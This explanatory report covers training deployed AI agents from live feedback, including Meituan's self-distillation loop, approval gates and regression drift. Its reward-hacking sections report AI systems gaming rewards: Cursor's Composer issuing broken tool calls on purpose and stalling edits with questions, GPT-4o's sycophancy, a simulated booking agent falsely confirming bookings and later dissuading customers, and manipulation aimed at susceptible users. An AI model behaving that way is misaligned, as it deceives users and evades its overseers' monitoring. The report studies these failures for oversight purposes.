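Distillation usually trains a small model to imitate a larger one. In self-distillation, the teacher and the student start as the same model but receive different inputs. The student receives the conversation up to the wrong decision. The teacher also receives a note that explains what went wrong, quotes the rules and gives the verified repair.

The student generates a new reply. At each point in that reply, the teacher computes the probabilities it would assign to the next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, while the teacher stays frozen for the whole round. The goal is for the student to behave as if it had been given the note, in conversations where there is no note.

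If the student gives token $v$ the probability $p_t(v)$ at position $t$ and the teacher gives it $q_t(v)$, the loss at that position is

$$\ell_t = \max\left( \sum_{v \in S_t} q_t(v)\,\log\frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)},\; 0 \right),$$

where $S_t$ contains the 32 tokens that the teacher considers most likely. The loss is large where the teacher strongly favours a token that the student considers unlikely.

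Suppose that, at one point in the dessert conversation, the reply can continue in only two ways: with a report on the old order or with a question about which order the customer means. The student gives the report a probability of 80 percent and the question 20 percent. The teacher, which is given the note, gives them 10 and 90 percent. The loss is $0.1\log(0.1/0.8) + 0.9\log(0.9/0.2) \approx 1.15$, and training pushes the student towards asking. Where the reply apologises for the trouble, the note doesn't change the probabilities, so the loss is zero. Training therefore leaves most of the student's behaviour unchanged.

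Jiang and colleagues compared this with two common methods that train on fixed texts, starting all three from V4 and using the same repairs. Ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches the model to reproduce the repaired reply word for word, made it issue tool calls continuously. It failed a single-case trial run and never reached the full test. Preference training, which teaches the model to favour the repaired reply over the faulty one, produced an agent that handed customers to human staff in its first turn and passed only 15.1 percent of simulated cases. Its rate of confirmed failures was still slightly lower than the self-distilled model's, at 1.88 percent against 1.97 percent, because an agent that hands every customer to staff has little opportunity to make mistakes.

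Jiang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the small number of examples. In their account, training on a few hundred fixed texts adjusts every weight in the network, and nothing preserves the rest of its behaviour. This is plausible, since ordinary fine-tuning had worked well for V0 with about fifty times as much data. But they report only one attempt with each rival method, and a lower learning rate or an update to fewer weights might have prevented the collapse.

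Self-distillation does not suit every model either. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of the method, reports that giving the teacher extra information made "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, up to 17 percent worse in relative terms, but helped models tuned to follow instructions directly. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) attributes the harm to feedback on individual tokens, which can suppress the exploration that long reasoning depends on. CARE-31B comes from an instruction-tuned model, so its results are weak evidence about reasoning models. The review also describes an "imitation gap", in which a student learns poorly from a teacher that acts on facts the student cannot see. Keeta bans unknowable facts from its repairs, which should reduce that risk.

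### Testing and approving the candidate

The trained candidate first handles 559 simulated customer-service cases. Software generates the cases from the current operating rules and then freezes them, so every candidate faces the same test. In one type of case, the records show that an order has arrived, but the customer has received nothing. The agent can learn about the delivery record only by looking it up, and the simulated customer disputes it only after the agent mentions it. A separate program holds the order data, and a refund happens only if that program carries it out, whatever the agent tells the customer.

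The agent passes a case if it took the required steps, did nothing forbidden and left the order data in the right state. Checking the agent's actions as well as the data avoids a weakness of the airline test, which checks only the final database. The inspection procedure then examines the same simulated conversations for confirmed failures, including poor language and cases where the agent broke a rule but still reached the correct outcome.

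Two percentages go into the combined score: $\text{Acc}$, the share of simulated cases passed, and $R$, the rate of confirmed failures. For a model with weights $\theta$ the score is

$$S(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{Acc}(\theta) + \big(100 - R(\theta)\big)\right],$$

and a candidate $\theta'$ may replace the version in service $\theta_k$ only if

$$S(\theta') \ge S(\theta_k).$$

V5 qualified because it scored 96.07, above V4's 95.53. It passed 526 of the 559 cases, six fewer than V4, but the number of conversations with confirmed failures fell from 23 to 11. That looks like a good trade if both kinds of error matter equally, which is how the formula weights them. But six customers who never get their refunds may matter more than twelve who get a clumsy reply. The combined score did rule out the preference-trained agent, which scored only 56.61 but would have passed a gate based on confirmed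 failures alone.

A qualifying candidate then serves some of Keeta's customers while GPT-5.4 serves others. The main measure is customer satisfaction, the share of ratings that are four or five stars. A person makes the final decision, and the previous version stays available for rollback.

The published rule sets no minimum for the online comparison. V1 trailed GPT-5.4 by 8.0 points of satisfaction, compared with 4.6 for V0, but the engineers still built V2 from V1. They may have had good reasons, such as the small number of ratings or the expectation that the next round would help. Jiang and colleagues do not describe what the approver looked at, and all five candidates in their report went into service.

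### What five rounds achieved

| Version | Confirmed failures (%) | Simulated cases passed (%) | Combined score | Satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 6.42 | 93.00 | 93.29 | −4.57 |
| V1 | 4.35 | 93.12 | 94.39 | −8.02 |
| V2 | 4.72 | 94.58 | 94.93 | −4.87 |
| V3 | 4.47 | 95.30 | 95.42 | −3.13 |
| V4 | 4.11 | 95.17 | 95.53 | +0.34 |
| V5 | 1.97 | 94.10 | 96.07 | +1.73 |
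| GPT-5.4 | 4.60 | 96.80 | 96.10 | – |

Confirmed failures fell from 6.42 to 1.97 percent, less than half of GPT-5.4's rate. Simulation accuracy rose from 93.0 to 94.1 percent, and satisfaction went from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4 to 1.7 points above it. V5 also cut the median reply time by 27.7 percent. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a complete switch to V5 would lower the cost of serving an order by 70.5 percent, excluding the cost of research and extra operations staff.

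Almost all of the fall in confirmed failures came in the first and last rounds, with little change between V1 and V4. A rough calculation that treats the 559 cases as independent suggests that the overall fall is much larger than chance would explain, but that the gain in simulation accuracy could be due to chance. V5 still fails about 15 more of the simulated cases than GPT-5.4 does.

Jiang and colleagues built the system and also designed and ran its tests. A more specific concern is that the outside model's inspection procedure both finds failures for training and counts each candidate's confirmed failures, a count that makes up half of the combined score. The training and test cases are separate, so CARE-31B could not have memorised the answers. But it could still have learned to avoid what this particular model flags, including things customers do not mind, without becoming much better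 at the job.

The results fit that worry to some extent. The measure that depends on the inspector improved by 69 percent, while simulation accuracy, which depends on the required steps and the resulting order data, hardly changed. Satisfaction depends on none of these, and its improvement is the best evidence that the loop helped customers. But V5's lead of 1.7 points is not statistically significant (p = 0.47), and Jiang and colleagues rightly claim only parity. Judging from their published p-values, even the 6.3-point swing between V0 and V5 is of borderline statistical significance.

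The 1.97 percent figure is also less certain than it looks. The team picked V5 as the best of four variants using the same 559 cases that produced this figure, which tends to overstate the winner's performance. V5's 11 failures exclude one conversation that remained undetermined. The team reviewed the four variants in separate batches, which it did not finalise in the same way. Several other percentages, including GPT-5.4's 4.60 and V0's 6.42, do not correspond to any whole number of cases out of 559. Dropped cases or averages over repeated runs could explain this.

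Jiang and colleagues list further limitations. They have not measured how closely the simulated customers resemble real ones or reported how often the inspector agrees with human reviewers across Keeta's languages. Engineers changed the harness between versions, so the trend from V0 to V5 does not reflect training alone, although each change applied to GPT-5.4 at the same time. The test covers only the current operating rules, so it would not detect if the model got worse at following older ones.

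The evidence supports the claim that the loop made a much cheaper model about as satisfactory to customers as GPT-5.4. It does not yet show that CARE-31B makes fewer than half as many mistakes. A blind comparison by human reviewers who speak the customers' languages could settle the question of mistakes at modest cost.

### A smaller loop at NVIDIA

Most organisations have far less to work with than Meituan. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA tried to improve NVInfo, an internal assistant that answers employees' questions from company documents. NVInfo routes each question to one of seven specialised components, rephrases it as a search query, retrieves documents and writes an answer.

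Employees could give each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In three months they gave 1,224 ratings, 495 of them negative. With about 2,000 questions a week, that was roughly one answer in twenty. A wrong answer that nobody noticed left no signal, whereas Meituan's inspectors screen conversations whether or not the customer complains.

The team traced 26 of the 495 complaints to routing errors. For example, NVInfo sent "How many vacation days does NVIDIA Canada have?" to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. The team estimated from a manual review of 250 complaints that rephrasing errors caused about 16 more. In one case, NVInfo expanded "RESS planning team" to "Resource Planning team", but RESS stands for Real Estate and Site Services. The team's repairs did not address the remaining 453 complaints (91.5 percent), which had other causes.

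An AI judge that helped look for routing errors flagged 140 cases, of which 32 were real errors. Shukla and colleagues report that the judge detected routing errors at a rate of 77 percent, but 77 percent is also the share of its flags that were false alarms (108 of 140). If the loop had trained the router on the judge's verdicts without a human check, most of the corrections would have been wrong.

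The team combined the 32 corrections with 729 other examples, removed duplicates, and fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights to replace the 70-billion-weight router. Accuracy stayed at 96 percent, while the time per decision fell from 0.26 to 0.08 seconds. For rephrasing, accuracy rose from 73.8 to 77.5 percent, but a larger model had generated both the test questions and the training questions from four real examples. Shukla and colleagues do not report whether employees gave fewer negative ratings afterwards.

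Ordinary fine-tuning worked for NVIDIA's router with about 400 training examples, although it had made Meituan's CARE-31B collapse with 280. So a small dataset does not by itself make ordinary fine-tuning collapse. The tasks differ greatly, since the router only has to choose among seven destinations. The training methods differed too. NVIDIA's team trained a small set of added weights and left the original network unchanged, whereas Meituan's team updated the whole network.

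### When to change instructions, tools or weights

The routing rules of Jiang and colleagues and *CoTrace* largely agree. Combined, and with missing facts added as a separate case, they suggest the following:

| What the trace shows | What to change |
|---|---|
| The evidence does not support the verdict, or the grading program crashed | The verifier, and discard the label |
| A timeout, a full disk or a network fault | The infrastructure |
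| The agent followed a rule that is wrong, missing or ambiguous | The instructions |
| The agent lacked a fact, such as the meaning of an acronym | The instructions or memory |
| A tool returned wrong data, rejected a valid call or hid an error | The tool or control code |
| The rules were clear and the tools worked, but the agent keeps making the same mistake | The weights |

Investigators should consider training late in the process, because it is the hardest kind of change to review and because a model that has learned to compensate for a broken tool may behave oddly once the tool is fixed. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) adds that failures often come from the way the harness presents information and actions, not just from the model's reasoning. A list of company acronyms therefore seems a better fix for NVIDIA's trouble with "RESS" than training. Anyone could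 read and correct the list, and it could include acronyms that appeared after the last round of training.

Even a weakness in the model does not always require training to fix. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) sorts agents' failures by the ability that was lacking, such as choosing the right tool or following instructions, and matches them with changes to the context, the tools or the agent's control loop. It also notes that agents break instructions most often when the instructions are long and complex, so an operator who responds to every failure by adding another instruction may eventually make the agent worse at following all of them.

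Training is most useful when the mistakes form a pattern too varied to write down as a rule. People can ask about holidays, benefits and payroll in many different ways, and examples convey the distinctions better than a list of instructions. Without adaptation, NVIDIA's small router chose correctly 14 percent of the time. Prompt-tuning, which adapts the model's input without changing its weights, raised this to 86 percent, and fine-tuning raised it to 96 percent.

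The airline's unconfirmed cancellations could belong in three rows of the table. If the agent took the incomplete list in its rules literally, adding the missing word should be enough. If the agent ignores a clear rule in many different conversations, training may help, though a trained model can still occasionally break the rule. If the airline wants no unconfirmed cancellations, it should change the cancellation function to refuse any call without a recorded "yes", whatever caused the original mistake.

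## What happens when the feedback signal rewards the wrong thing?

An airline might train its agent to reduce complaints about cancelled bookings. The agent could do this by asking customers before cancelling. But if the airline counts only complaints made in the chat, the agent could also reduce them by sending a vague message that leaves customers unaware of the cancellation until they reach the airport. Training favours both behaviours equally because they earn the same reward.

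*Reward misspecification* is a gap between the feedback that trains a system and what its operators want. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that exploits this gap to score well without doing what the operators want.

Operators of a loop that learns from live use cannot directly observe whether they have served someone well, so they use stand-ins, and some gap between the stand-in and the real goal is almost unavoidable. NVIDIA used thumbs-down ratings. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new model for its Copilot programming assistant gave users suggestions with 20 percent more "accepted and retained characters". Programmers often keep code because it is right, but they also keep code with bugs they haven't found yet. Similarly, a customer may stop complaining because they are satisfied or because they have given up.

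### Why training widens the gap

A stand-in can be a good measure and still be a bad training target. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains this by separating the true usefulness of a reply, $u$, from the operator's estimate of it from data, $\hat{r}$. The data come mostly from earlier models' replies, on which $\hat{r}$ may closely match $u$. Training then makes the model produce more replies with a high $\hat{r}$. Some of these score well because they are good, and others because the estimate is too high. As training moves the model further from its old behaviour, the old data become less useful for telling the two apart.

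Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chat model on the heart emojis that users of the Meta AI chatbot attach to about one message in a thousand. They first built a small model to predict which replies would get a heart. Across ten chat models that had not been trained directly to earn hearts, the small model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users gave.

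The team then used the predictor as a reward to train three versions of a chat model that differed only in the weight given to the hearts. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

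Users gave more hearts, roughly 1,280 per million prompts instead of 1,000. But the helpfulness score fell as the weight on hearts rose. That score comes from a separate model trained on paid annotators' judgements. Han and colleagues had found that hearts and helpfulness were generally positively correlated, so this trade-off was not obvious from their finding.

Training on hearts probably taught the model to say goodbye because training reinforces anything that predicts the reward, and a farewell predicts a heart even though it does not make a conversation pleasant. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. In one conversation, the most heavily trained version said goodbye turn after turn to someone who was typing gibberish. The two heart-trained versions also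 asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

A later Meta project went wrong in a similar way. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. During training of the twelfth version, the reward model scored its replies above its predecessor's in 70.7 percent of comparisons on user conversations, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent. A second reward score, based on internal conversations, dropped to 43.7 percent. In the live test that followed, active users' engagement with the twelfth version fell by 2.9 percent.

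Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65 percent as a warning, an unusual safeguard because it flags candidates for scoring too well. Meituan's gate has no such limit and accepts any rise in its combined score. Engagement is itself a stand-in for users' benefit, and people who spend longer talking to a chatbot are not necessarily better off.

### Cursor's training of Composer on live use

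Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its programming agent Composer on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes the method. "RL" is reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high reward. Cursor uses real users because simulated projects, where programming agents usually learn, reproduce a computer well but not the person who directs the agent.

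Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of Composer. Software turns the users' responses into rewards and calculates a change to all the model's weights. Cursor then runs automatic tests on the new version, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and deploys it if the results show no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can encounter four or five versions in a day.

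The speed has a technical purpose, because this kind of training works best on data produced by the version being updated. With older data, training is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and delays fell by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are probably close to what the reward already counts, so they are better evidence that training increased the reward than that the code improved.

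Jackson and colleagues do not describe a person approving each new version. If nobody does, Composer's weight updates are unsupervised, even though people at Cursor control the reward and the tests. Those people had to use that control at least twice.

The first problem involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained a broken call. Composer then learned to issue broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because it never received a negative reward for them. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples.

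The second problem was harder to see. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer could not lose reward for code it never wrote. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some of these questions were useful, since Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and without a correction Composer would have edited less and less. Engineers monitoring the model noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward to stabilise it.

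### Why breaking a tool call can pay

Simple invented rewards show why the broken calls paid off. Suppose a successful task earns +1, a failed task earns −1, and an attempt that Cursor discards counts as 0. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, an honest attempt earns on average

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p - 1.$$

The expected score for trying a task is negative whenever the agent's chance of success, $p$, is below 0.5. A broken call scores 0, so the agent does better by breaking the call on any task it would probably fail. At $p = 0.2$, for example, trying scores −0.6 on average. If a broken call scored −1 instead, trying would be better at every $p$ above zero.

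The agent needs no plan to deceive anyone for this to happen. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, set out the training rule for Cursor's autocomplete tool, in which the average reward $J$ changes with the weights according to

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\; R(s,a)\right].$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, and $R$ is the reward. An action with a negative reward becomes less likely, while one with a reward of zero has no direct effect. But the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so on a hard task each penalty for an honest attempt shifts some probability to the broken call, even though the broken call earns no reward.

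The problem can also make the operator's figures look better. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80 percent of 50 easy tasks and 20 percent of 50 hard ones. If it attempts them all honestly, it completes 40 easy tasks and 10 hard ones, a success rate of 50 percent. If it breaks its call on every hard task, it completes only the 40 easy ones. But Cursor would discard the hard tasks, so the measured success rate would rise to 80 percent (40 out of 50) even though the agent had become less useful.

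Cursor uses nearly the same structure on purpose in its autocomplete tool, Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version in which a suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if not, while showing nothing earns 0. The average reward for a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so Tab should stay silent when the chance of acceptance is below 25 percent. That is the intended result, because bad suggestions distract people. The new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28 percent higher. Multiplying the two implies about as many accepted suggestions as before, with far fewer that users had to ignore.

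The two cases differ in whether the operator wants the agent to hold back. Tab's designers decided when silence was better than a guess. With Composer's broken calls, the data-cleaning rule created a threshold that nobody had chosen. The repair removes that threshold, but an operator may still want the agent to admit that a task is too hard. If an honest admission scored −0.2 in the example above, the agent would get a higher expected score by admitting this whenever $p$ was below 0.4.

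Clarifying questions are hard to reward correctly because some feedback signals encourage too many and others too few. Cursor's reward for edits encouraged too many questions. Nie and colleagues found that users tend not to give a thumbs-up when a chatbot asks an early question, but do give one to the concrete answer that follows. A model that learns from these ratings therefore comes to prefer long answers over questions. An airline trying to teach its agent to ask "are you sure?" could instead teach it to stop asking if it trained the agent on these ratings.

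### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using every week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. The updated model was noticeably *sycophantic*, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for AI models that pursue people's approval, often by flattering or agreeing with them, instead of improving their answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* mentions an experiment in which the model applauded acute psychotic episodes.

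The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in the weighting of two sensible feedback signals can be enough to favour flattery. In an invented example, a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. With 70 percent of the weight on the main signal, the frank reply wins by 0.71 to 0.69, but at 60 percent the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

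Before its release, the model generally did well in offline tests, and the small number of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly" off, and others were concerned about its tone and style.

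OpenAI therefore had to choose between encouraging numbers and a vague human objection. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

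The Decoder also summarises a *New York Times* investigation that describes a much clearer warning. According to the investigation, a version known internally as "HH" won the live comparison because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone then warned that it was too sycophantic, but management approved it anyway. OpenAI maintains that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The accounts agree on the most important point for supervision, that the people who approved the release had heard a relevant objection and let favourable user data outweigh it. The investigation also found that the restored version was somewhat sycophantic, so the rollback did not eliminate the problem.

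OpenAI then promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before every launch, and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch even when live comparisons look good. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional trial phase for interested users, and said it would give hands-on testing more weight. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

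The power to block a launch is probably the most valuable of these changes. A new test for sycophancy helps only with sycophancy, and the next unwanted trait may also have no test. Letting testers block a release over a problem that nobody can measure yet gives some protection, provided that they notice the problem and managers accept the delay.

### How repairs can favour hidden failures

Researchers had already seen more extreme results in simulations. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, much like the airline's, the agent tried to book a ticket for a customer, but the booking tool returned an error. The customer could not see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the agent mentioned it. Within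 a few rounds of training, the agent learned to claim the booking had succeeded.

Williams and colleagues then tried to fix the training by using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it judged harmful before the agent could learn from them. The false confirmations stopped, but the agent began to talk customers out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The customer still went without a ticket, and this behaviour was much harder for the filter to detect as harmful.

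In any loop that repairs only the failures it detects, the failures that remain after many rounds are increasingly ones that the monitors cannot detect. Several kinds of bad behaviour may earn a high reward. When monitors catch one kind and engineers train it away, the kinds that monitors miss still earn the reward. This can happen even if no one intends it and the system does not know that it is being monitored.

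Suppose an agent fails in 20 of every 100 conversations. Ten of the failures are overt, and monitors catch 90 percent of them. The other ten are hidden, and monitors catch 10 percent of them. The table compares two possible results of repairing every failure the monitors catch.

| Per 100 conversations | Overt failures | Hidden failures | All failures | Failures the monitors count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
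| Before repair | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| After repair, if every caught failure becomes correct behaviour | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1.8 |
| After repair, if the caught overt failures turn into hidden ones | 1 | 18 | 19 | 2.7 |

If every caught failure becomes correct behaviour, real failures fall by half, though the monitors report a fall of 82 percent. If overt failures become hidden ones instead, as happened with the booking agent, the monitors still report a fall of 73 percent, but almost nothing has improved. An operator who sees only the monitors' figures could not reliably tell these cases apart.

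A repair that removes the underlying cause can reduce both visible and hidden failures, so the argument does not imply that hidden failures always become more common or that operators should leave visible ones alone. The bias also depends on monitors missing some kinds of failure more often than others. If they checked conversations at random and judged each one accurately, for example, they would miss every kind equally often, and repairs would not favour any particular kind. For this reason, it helps that CARE examines some conversations that its screening model rates as unremarkable.

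Standard tests may not reveal harmful behaviour that a model directs at only some users. In another experiment, Williams and colleagues made only 2 percent of the simulated users in a therapy-like setting susceptible to manipulation. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement while behaving properly with the rest. It scored no worse on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training. Adding ordinary safety examples throughout training improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75 percent of the data.

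These users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems. The later work at Meta and OpenAI involved real people and found milder effects, such as needless farewells and flattery. That work makes the basic mechanism much more credible, but neither company reported false booking confirmations or harm targeted at a few susceptible users.

Nie and colleagues are more optimistic about repeated repair. Over 15 versions, they saw unwanted behaviours such as needless refusals and too many emojis rise and then fall within a few rounds, and they describe their process as self-correcting. But they were tracking these behaviours, and a team that acts on the problems it tracks should expect those problems to diminish. Their results therefore reveal little about behaviours they did not track.

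Their own experiment with emojis shows that a repair can miss the cause of a problem. They hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not favour them, yet the average number per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the chat model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. They detected the failure of this first repair only because they were also counting emojis directly.

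*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) argues that designing a perfect objective and filtering every hack out of the training data is extremely difficult. It proposes using a detector to monitor the model's internal activity during use for a pattern associated with reward hacking, and dampening that pattern when it passes a threshold. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the model is not trained to evade the detector. That advantage would disappear if an operator later used the detector's output as a training reward.

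### Do real users expose the hacks?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities to hack its reward, because every step from data collection to scoring can contain a flaw. But they argue that hacks are harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and will object. Each attempted hack therefore helps developers find a flaw in the training system.

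Simulated training has its own problems. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes one training run in which people merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of simulated tasks. One environment leaked the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left reference solutions where the agent could find them. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives similar examples from made-up programming tasks for a later model. When asked to rebuild a deleted function, the model worked out part of the answer from a leftover cache file it had found. A benchmark that checks only whether the final code works would reward this.

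Live use also exposed failures that other tests had missed. Meta's reward model strongly favoured the twelfth version of its character model, and only the live test showed that users engaged with it less. A public backlash exposed GPT-4o's flattery within days, after OpenAI's offline tests had found nothing alarming.

Some evidence suggests that direct signals from users are better training targets than a model's predictions of them. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two in a system that recommends videos. Training on users' actual behaviour raised watch time by 0.610 percent and video views by 0.647 percent, while training with a learned reward model raised them by 0.537 percent and 0.505 percent. The result suggests that direct feedback avoids some prediction errors, but watch time is close to what the training rewards, so the result cannot show whether viewers were glad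 to have watched more.

Cursor's argument is strongest for failures that users notice, dislike and can report soon, and much weaker for other failures. The simulated customer with the false booking confirmation gave a good rating because she did not know about the error. Real users tried GPT-4o's update before its release, and their approval helped it get released. *The New York Times* reported that even before that update, OpenAI's chief executive was receiving emails from people who had never felt so well understood, which turned out to be a sign that the chatbot was validating delusions.

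Programming may be safer than conversation in this respect, since code that fails to run annoys people whatever the agent says about it. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If an edit contains a security flaw that nobody discovers for three months, it will count as kept, and by then Cursor could have released hundreds of new versions.

Cursor's own two cases also offer little evidence that users catch reward hacking. Engineers caught the excess of clarifying questions by monitoring the rate of edits, and Jackson and colleagues do not say how the broken calls were discovered. For Composer 2.5, the company credits automated monitoring tools with catching it. Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is true, but reward hacking is a problem because the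 reward may not capture what they want.

Live users are therefore a useful additional check, but a weak substitute for one that is independent of the reward. Cursor could, for example, have programmers check a random sample of kept edits a month later for faults the original users missed. If the findings stayed out of the reward, training could not directly optimise against them, but engineers could still use them to decide whether the reward needed repair. This check would be slow compared with a five-hour cycle, and users would be working with any faulty versions in the meantime.

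## How can a series of approved updates still lead to drift?

A series of updates that reviewers approved for good reasons can make a system drift from its intended behaviour, as reward hacking can.

Approved updates can still lead to drift in four ways. Each update may make the system worse by too little for anyone to notice. A repair may change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Conditions may change after an approval, so that the approval no longer holds. Customers or other systems may react to an update in a way that cancels its benefit. A check that catches one of these problems can miss the others.

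### Small losses that add up

Suppose the airline's agent handles 95 percent of cases correctly, and each release is half a percentage point worse than the one before. After twenty releases it handles 85 percent. On a test of 559 cases, the size of CARE's, the measured difference between two versions has a standard error of about 1.3 points if the runs are independent. The airline couldn't reliably detect a half-point loss with that test, and would need about 15,000 cases for the loss to equal two standard errors. But if the airline kept the original agent and tested every release against it on the same 559 cases, the loss would reach two standard errors by about the sixth release.

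Statisticians who study drug trials call this kind of decline *bio-creep*. A trial may show only that a new drug is not much worse than the current one. If the new drug then becomes the standard for the next trial, a run of successful trials can end with a drug that is clearly worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) asked in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* whether the same could happen to medical software that learns from patient data. At the time, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved only software that stays fixed but had just proposed letting manufacturers release updates under a procedure agreed in advance.

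In their simulations, a manufacturer keeps submitting new versions of a diagnostic program. The regulator looks at *sensitivity*, the share of sick patients the program detects, and *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. If $m_k(f)$ is version $f$'s result on measure $k$, a candidate $f'$ is acceptable relative to $f$ when

$$m_k(f') \ge m_k(f) - \epsilon \ \text{ for both measures, and } \ m_k(f') > m_k(f) \ \text{ for at least one.}$$

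Feng and colleagues set the tolerance $\epsilon$ at 0.05, or five points. Some tolerance is sensible, since a large gain in sensitivity may be worth a small loss in specificity. But in one simulation, each candidate lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, with the losses alternating between the two. Every candidate was acceptable compared with the one before it, but both measures fell by a net 1.25 points every two steps.

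In a second simulation, the candidates improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table gives the sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

| A candidate must be acceptable relative to | Candidates slowly worsen | Candidates improve, then fall and rise |
|---|---|---|
| (No updates allowed) | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| The latest approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
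| The first approved version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Every version approved so far | 0.778 | 0.799 |

In the first simulation, comparing each candidate only with the latest version let through about nine harmful updates and lowered the score by seven points. Comparing candidates with the first version prevented this but worked badly in the second simulation, because once the program had improved a lot, a much worse candidate could still beat the weak original and replace the current version. Comparison with the first version therefore reveals a decline from the starting point but not the loss of later gains. Requiring a candidate to be acceptable relative to every approved version worked in both simulations.

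The stricter rule also limits the number of lucky passes. If twenty unacceptable candidates each have a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is 64 percent. Feng and colleagues therefore give the regulator an error budget. If $\alpha_t$ is the chance of wrongly approving the candidate submitted at time $t$, the rule requires

$$\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{window}} \alpha_t \le 0.2$$

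over a moving window of 15 rounds, which leaves roughly 1.3 percent for each candidate. A variant returns some of the budget whenever a new version proves strictly better than the previous best. It does not reward mere approvals, because a manufacturer could earn those endlessly by alternating between two equally acceptable versions.

The strict rule slows progress. When every candidate was a large improvement, the strict rule and the looser comparison with the latest version both ended at a sensitivity of 0.80. Averaged over the whole run, sensitivity was 0.753 under the strict rule and 0.771 under the looser comparison. For most medical software, that difference seems small enough to accept.

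CARE's gate has a similar weakness. It compares a candidate only with the deployed version, and one half of the combined score can keep falling as long as the other half rises.

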